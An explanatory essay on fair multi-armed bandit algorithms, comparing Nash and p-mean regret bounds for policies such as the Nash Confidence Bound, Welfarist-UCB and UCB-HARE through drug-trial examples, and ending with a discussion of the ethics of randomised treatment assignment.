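Barman and colleagues show that UCB can have high Nash regret because it makes no random choices. In their example, arm 1 has a mean reward of (2e)^(−T) and arm 2 always gives 1. Arm 1 almost certainly gives 0 every time, so UCB pulls it in the same rounds in almost every run. A patient who arrives in one of those rounds has an expected reward of at most e^(−T).

Each patient who gets the useless drug multiplies the geometric mean by at most (e^(−T))^(1/T) = 1/e, or about 0.37, regardless of the number of patients. UCB pulls arm 1, the useless drug, at least log T times, which reduces the geometric mean to at most 1/T. With 10,000 patients, about 17 get the useless drug. Ordinary regret is then about 0.0017 per round, while Nash regret is above 0.9999.

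The result depends on how close the worse drug's mean is to zero. If it were 0.001, the same 17 patients would cause a Nash regret of only about 0.012. But a drug with no effect is quite possible, and if its mean is exactly 0, giving it to a single patient makes the geometric mean 0. UCB would do this because it starts by pulling every arm once.

The remedy is to pull arms at random in the early rounds. With k arms, each patient gets the best one with probability 1/k, so their expected reward is at least μ*/k even if all the other arms are worthless. Giving 1,000 of 100,000 patients one of ten drugs at random lowers the geometric mean by at most 2.3% and the arithmetic mean by at most 0.9%, so the geometric mean is only moderately more sensitive to this kind of exploration.

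### The Nash Confidence Bound

Barman and colleagues' policy combines random exploration with a modified UCB score:

1. For the first 16√(kT log T / log k) rounds, pull an arm at random, with equal probabilities.
2. After that, give each arm a score: its average reward so far plus 4√(average · log T / n), where n is its number of pulls.
3. Pull the arm with the highest score.

Unlike UCB's bonus, this bonus depends on the arm's average reward. After the same number of pulls, an arm with an average of 0.01 gets only a ninth of the bonus of an arm with an average of 0.81. The smaller bonus is still large enough, because rewards between 0 and 1 vary little when their mean is close to zero. Keeping it small stops the policy from returning to a nearly useless arm just because the arm's mean is uncertain.

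The proof has five main steps:

1. If μ* is below about 32√(k log k · log T / T), there is nothing to prove, because regret can't exceed μ*. The remaining steps assume a larger μ*.
2. In the random phase, every patient's expected reward is at least μ*/k. This phase therefore multiplies the geometric mean by at least 1 − 16√(k log k · log T / T).
3. By the end of that phase, the policy has very probably pulled every arm often enough for accurate estimates. From then on, the best arm's score never falls below μ*, and the policy never pulls an arm with a very small mean.
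4. Any arm that the policy still pulls must have had a score of at least μ*. If its total number of pulls is n, its mean is therefore at least μ* − 8√(μ* log T / (n − 1)).
5. These means are all at least half of μ*, and in that range the logarithm behaves almost like a straight line. The losses in the geometric mean therefore nearly add up, as they do for ordinary regret, to a total of order √(k log T / T).

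The Nash regret is thus at most of order √(k log k · log T / T). Nash regret is never lower than ordinary regret, so the usual lower bound of order √(k/T) also applies to it, and the two bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

Because the constants are large, about 124,000 of a million patients get a random drug when there are ten drugs, and the proved bound is still above 0.5. A second version of the policy removes the factor √(log k) by ending the random phase once some arm has produced enough total reward. With the constants in the proof, reaching that total would take about 650,000 patients if the best mean is 0.8. A third version doesn't need to know T in advance, but its bound is higher by a factor of log T.

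### Stricter exponents

A single bad round increases regret much more when the exponent is negative. Suppose 9,999 patients have an expected reward of 1 and one has 0.001. The regret is about 0.0007 at p = 0, 0.09 at p = −1 and 0.90 at p = −2.

In the max-min limit, learning can't remove the regret. Suppose only one of k drugs works and the hospital has no data. However it chooses the first patient's drug, at least one of the k drugs has a probability of at most 1/k of being chosen, and that drug may be the one that works. In that case the first patient's expected reward is at most μ*/k, so the smallest expected reward across patients is also at most μ*/k, however long the trial continues.

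Krishna and colleagues' Explore-then-UCB policy first pulls arms at random, then runs ordinary UCB. The random phase gets shorter as p becomes more negative, which exposes fewer patients to random assignment but provides less data. At p = −2, the policy's regret bound shrinks only as T^(−1/8).

The proof also assumes that every arm's mean is above a minimum, which excludes the example where UCB fails. Krishna and colleagues argue that this amounts to requiring positive means, because the minimum shrinks to zero as T grows. With ten arms and a million rounds, however, the minimum is above 1, so arms with rewards between 0 and 1 cannot satisfy the assumption.

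Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, reply that by the same reasoning, regret of order T^(−1/4) would be as good as regret of order T^(−1/2), since both vanish. Their policy, Welfarist-UCB, requires only that means are not negative, so individual rewards can be negative, as when a drug that helps on average harms someone. The policy goes through the arms in a new random order each time, until one arm's mean is clearly positive and the policy has pulled that arm often enough for a mean of that apparent size. It then switches to ordinary UCB. Every arm's bonus is now small compared with μ*, so UCB no longer pulls useless arms.

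A rough calculation gives the bound for p = −q. We ignore constants and logarithms and assume the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1.

1. Finding a good arm takes about 1/μ*² pulls of each arm, or k/μ*² rounds in all.
2. A patient in this phase may have an expected reward of only μ*/k. The p-mean averages the values m_t^(−q), so this patient counts k^q times as much as one who has μ*.
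3. The whole phase therefore causes a regret of about μ* · k^(q+1)/(μ*²T) = k^(q+1)/(μ*T). Regret is also never above μ*.
4. The worst case is the value of μ* at which these two limits are equal, which gives k^((q+1)/2)/√T.

The only lower bound at that time was √(k/T), for ordinary regret. At q = 2, the upper bound exceeded it by a factor of k, and nobody knew how much of this gap came from the objective and how much from pulling all arms equally often. In July 2026, *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, by Sarkar and colleagues, settled the question by proving that the lowest achievable regret is of order √(k^max(1,q)/T), up to logarithmic factors. The paper also gives a policy, UCB-HARE, that achieves it.

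The table shows the orders of all these bounds. The last column applies them to ten arms, a million rounds and q = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Policy or limit | p from 0 to 1 | p = −q, q up to 1 | p = −q, q above 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Confidence Bound (2022) | √(k/T) | No bound | No bound | None |
| Explore-then-UCB (2024), if all means are large enough | √(k/T) | k^(3/4)/T^(1/4) | √k/T^(1/(4q)) | 0.56 |
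| Welfarist-UCB (2025) | √(k/T) | k^((q+1)/2)/√T | k^((q+1)/2)/√T | 0.03 |
| UCB-HARE (2026) | Not its subject | √(k/T) | √(k^q/T) | 0.01 |
| Lower bound for any policy | √(k/T) | √(k/T) | √(k^q/T) | 0.01 |

Ordinary regret in this example would be about 0.003. Strict fairness at q = 2 roughly triples the unavoidable regret, and exploring all arms equally triples it again. Reaching 0.003 at q = 2 would take ten times as many patients. In general, it takes k^(q−1) times as many, or 10,000 times as many at q = 5. From q = 6 on, the example's lower bound is of order 1.

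Lowering the exponent from 1 to as far as −1 makes the objective fairer without changing the order of the regret. This is surprising, since the p-mean at −1 already gives a lot of weight to patients with poor prospects.

### A needle in a haystack

The new lower bound comes from a trial in which only one drug works:

1. One arm has mean μ, and all others have mean 0. All rewards have normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the learner doesn't know which arm is the good one.
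2. A patient's expected reward is μ times the chance that the learner picks the good arm. Without any data, this chance is 1/k on average over the possible positions of the good arm.
3. The useless arms give the same kind of rewards wherever the good arm is, so the learner gets direct evidence about its position only by pulling it. If the chance of doing so is s, one round provides at most s·μ²/(2σ²) units of information on average.
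4. Raising the chance from 1/k to a few times 1/k requires information of order 1/k. At the rate in step 3, this takes on the order of σ²/μ² rounds.
5. Each patient in those rounds counts about k^q times as much as one who gets the good arm. If μ = σ√(k^q/T), this is enough to cost a fixed fraction of μ, so the regret is of order σ√(k^q/T).

The worst case thus depends on drugs that do nothing. If every drug were at least half as good as the best, every patient's expected reward would be at least μ*/2 under any policy. No patient would then have more than 2^q times the weight of a patient whose expected reward is μ*, and for a fixed exponent the number of drugs would matter no more than it does for ordinary regret. A hospital that can rule out useless drugs before the trial avoids most of the extra regret that comes with strict fairness.

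### A safe anchor

Equal exploration is wasteful because it finds out about all the arms at about the same time. Until then, the best arm's chance of selection stays at 1/k. UCB-HARE instead tries to find one decent arm early and uses it to protect patients while the search continues:

1. Put the arms in a random order.
2. Divide the rounds into pairs. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which round is for testing.
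3. In the testing rounds, follow a fixed schedule that pulls the arm in place r about 1/r times as often as the first. With at least four arms, it starts with places 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 4.
4. In the other rounds, pull the anchor, the arm whose mean has the highest lower confidence limit, provided that this limit is above zero. If there is no such arm yet, pull the scheduled one again.
5. Once there is an anchor and every arm has had enough pulls relative to the anchor's confidence limit, switch to ordinary UCB.

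The number of pulls needed to show that an arm is good depends on μ*, which is unknown. Under the uneven schedule, the arms reach that number one after another, whatever it is. Once r arms have reached it, the best of the k arms is among them with probability r/k, because the order was random. A patient's expected reward is then at least of order μ*·r/k.

In the needle example with ten arms and q = 2, each arm needs about σ²/μ² pulls. Equal exploration takes ten times that many rounds, and each patient in those rounds counts 100 times as much as one given the good arm, for a total of 1,000 in units of σ²/μ². With the anchor, the weights fall from 100 to 25, 11 and so on down to 1 as the policy gets through the arms, for a total of about 155. The lower bound corresponds to 100.

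Without the coin in step 2, every second patient would be certain to get a testing round, and their expected reward could stay at μ*/k until the policy had tested all the arms.

Sarkar and colleagues simulated 50 arms with means between 10 and 1,000 and a noise of 20, and UCB-HARE's regret fell fastest. In another run, only five of 200 arms had means above 10. UCB-HARE's rewards rose in steps as it found better anchors, while Welfarist-UCB's stayed at about 25 until its exploration ended. Because the noise was small compared with the best means, a few pulls were enough to recognise a good arm. The constants matter more when rewards are noisier. With ten arms, a million rounds and a best mean equal to the noise, the proof only guarantees that the first phase ends within about 2.2 million rounds. The figure of 0.01 therefore shows how regret scales but is not guaranteed for a trial of that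 size.

### Treatments described by features

A trial of drug combinations and doses may have too many options to test each one. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of d numbers, such as the dose of each ingredient, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. In 2023, Sawarni and co-authors proved the first Nash regret bound for this problem, of order d^(5/4)/√T. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, by Sarkar and colleagues, lowers the bound to order d/√T, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and T = 100 million rounds, the bound falls from about 0.0018 to 0.001, ignoring constants.

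Picking one of infinitely many arms uniformly at random could give patients almost nothing on average, so the early rounds need a different lottery. It uses the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region made up of all mixtures of arms. A mixture of at most d + 1 arms has the ellipsoid's centre c as its average. Drawing from this mixture gives an expected reward of at least μ*/(d + 1), which we can check in three steps:

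1. Stretching the ellipsoid by a factor of d around its centre makes it cover every arm. The best arm is therefore c + d·(e − c) for some point e in the ellipsoid.
2. The point opposite e, which is 2c − e, also lies in the ellipsoid. It is a mixture of arms, so its expected reward can't be negative, and the reward at e is at most twice the reward at c.
3. The best arm's reward is therefore at most (d + 1) times the reward at c.

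In each early round, the algorithm tosses a coin to choose between this lottery and an arm selected to reveal the weights quickly. After those rounds, it uses a standard linear bandit policy.

The same paper gives the first p-mean bounds for linear bandits. For negative p they are of order d^(1+|p|/2)/√T, multiplied by |p| when p is below −1. It is still unknown whether these bounds are the best possible for strict exponents. The method has two versions, one based on UCB and one that eliminates arms in stages. In tests on arms built from two web-search datasets, both had lower Nash regret than the 2023 algorithm. The UCB version learned faster, but took about 16 hours to run 100 million rounds, compared with just over an hour for the elimination version.

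### Judging the path that the trial took

All these bounds use expected rewards calculated before the trial. In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) objects that a trial happens only once, so patients cannot average their luck over parallel runs. Ghosh therefore uses a stricter variant of Nash regret, which takes the geometric mean over the arms actually pulled before averaging over possible runs. Barman and colleagues had defined this variant but not bounded it for a whole trial. Ghosh calls it trajectory-wise Nash regret, and also bounds the regret of a single run with high probability.

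A random draw no longer protects anyone under this measure. If a patient gets a drug with mean 0, the geometric mean for that run is 0, whatever the chances were beforehand. Ghosh therefore assumes that every mean is above some positive minimum μ_min, which the policy doesn't need to know. His algorithm tries all arms in turn until one has produced enough total reward, then uses the Nash Confidence Bound score. Its trajectory-wise regret is at most of order

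√(k log T / T) + k · log T · log(1/μ_min) / T.

The first term is the same as in ordinary Nash regret. The second is small because giving one patient an arm with mean μ_i lowers the geometric mean by a fraction of at most log(μ*/μ_i)/T. With ten arms, a million rounds and μ_min = 0.001, the two terms are about 0.012 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

In simulations with 25 arms, a best mean of 0.9 and up to 10,000 rounds, trajectory-wise regret was higher than ordinary Nash regret, but the gap narrowed as the horizon grew.

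Ghosh's results cover only the geometric mean. Negative exponents would penalise realised paths far more heavily, because a single patient with a mean of 0.001 among 10,000 causes a regret of 0.90 at p = −2. Randomisation can't lower that figure, so any policy that tests such a drug even once would have high regret.

### Is a fair lottery enough for the patient who loses?

For the first patients, a lottery over treatments is hard to fault. Nobody knows which drug is better, so the hospital isn't denying any patient a drug it has reason to think is better. Assigning the drugs in a fixed order would help no more patients, and each patient's treatment would depend on their place in the queue.

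The argument gets weaker as results come in, because UCB-HARE keeps tossing its coin after it has found a drug that works. Suppose one of ten drugs has a mean reward equal to the noise level, the others do nothing, and there are a million patients. Even if the policy finds the good drug first, more than 1,000 patients must take each of the nine useless ones before the first phase ends. Ordinary UCB would try each useless drug only a few dozen times. Part of the difference comes from cautious constants, but a policy designed for strict fairness can still give more patients a bad treatment. A patient who loses the toss at that stage can object that the hospital already had a better drug. The p-mean of expected rewards does not account for this objection at any exponent, because it values a chance of a good drug the same as a certain reward of equal expected size.

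How serious the objection is depends on what a reward of zero means. A lottery over possible improvements seems acceptable if zero is the result of standard care, because patients who lose are then no worse off on average than they would be outside the trial. It seems unacceptable if zero means that an infection goes untreated while an effective drug is available.

Ghosh's measure depends on what happens to the patients who are treated badly, but not on how the hospital chose them. In the example with 50 such patients, the regret is about 0.079 whether they are the first to arrive or are picked at random. A hospital that did all its testing on patients from one poor district would score as well as one that drew lots.

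The hospital could partly satisfy both measures by shuffling the order of the arms before each pass, as Welfarist-UCB does. Ghosh's proof works for any order as long as each pass includes every arm once, so the trajectory-wise bound would still hold. Every early patient would also have an expected reward of at least μ*/k. Some patients would still get the worse drugs, but chance would decide which ones, and the bound would limit their combined loss.
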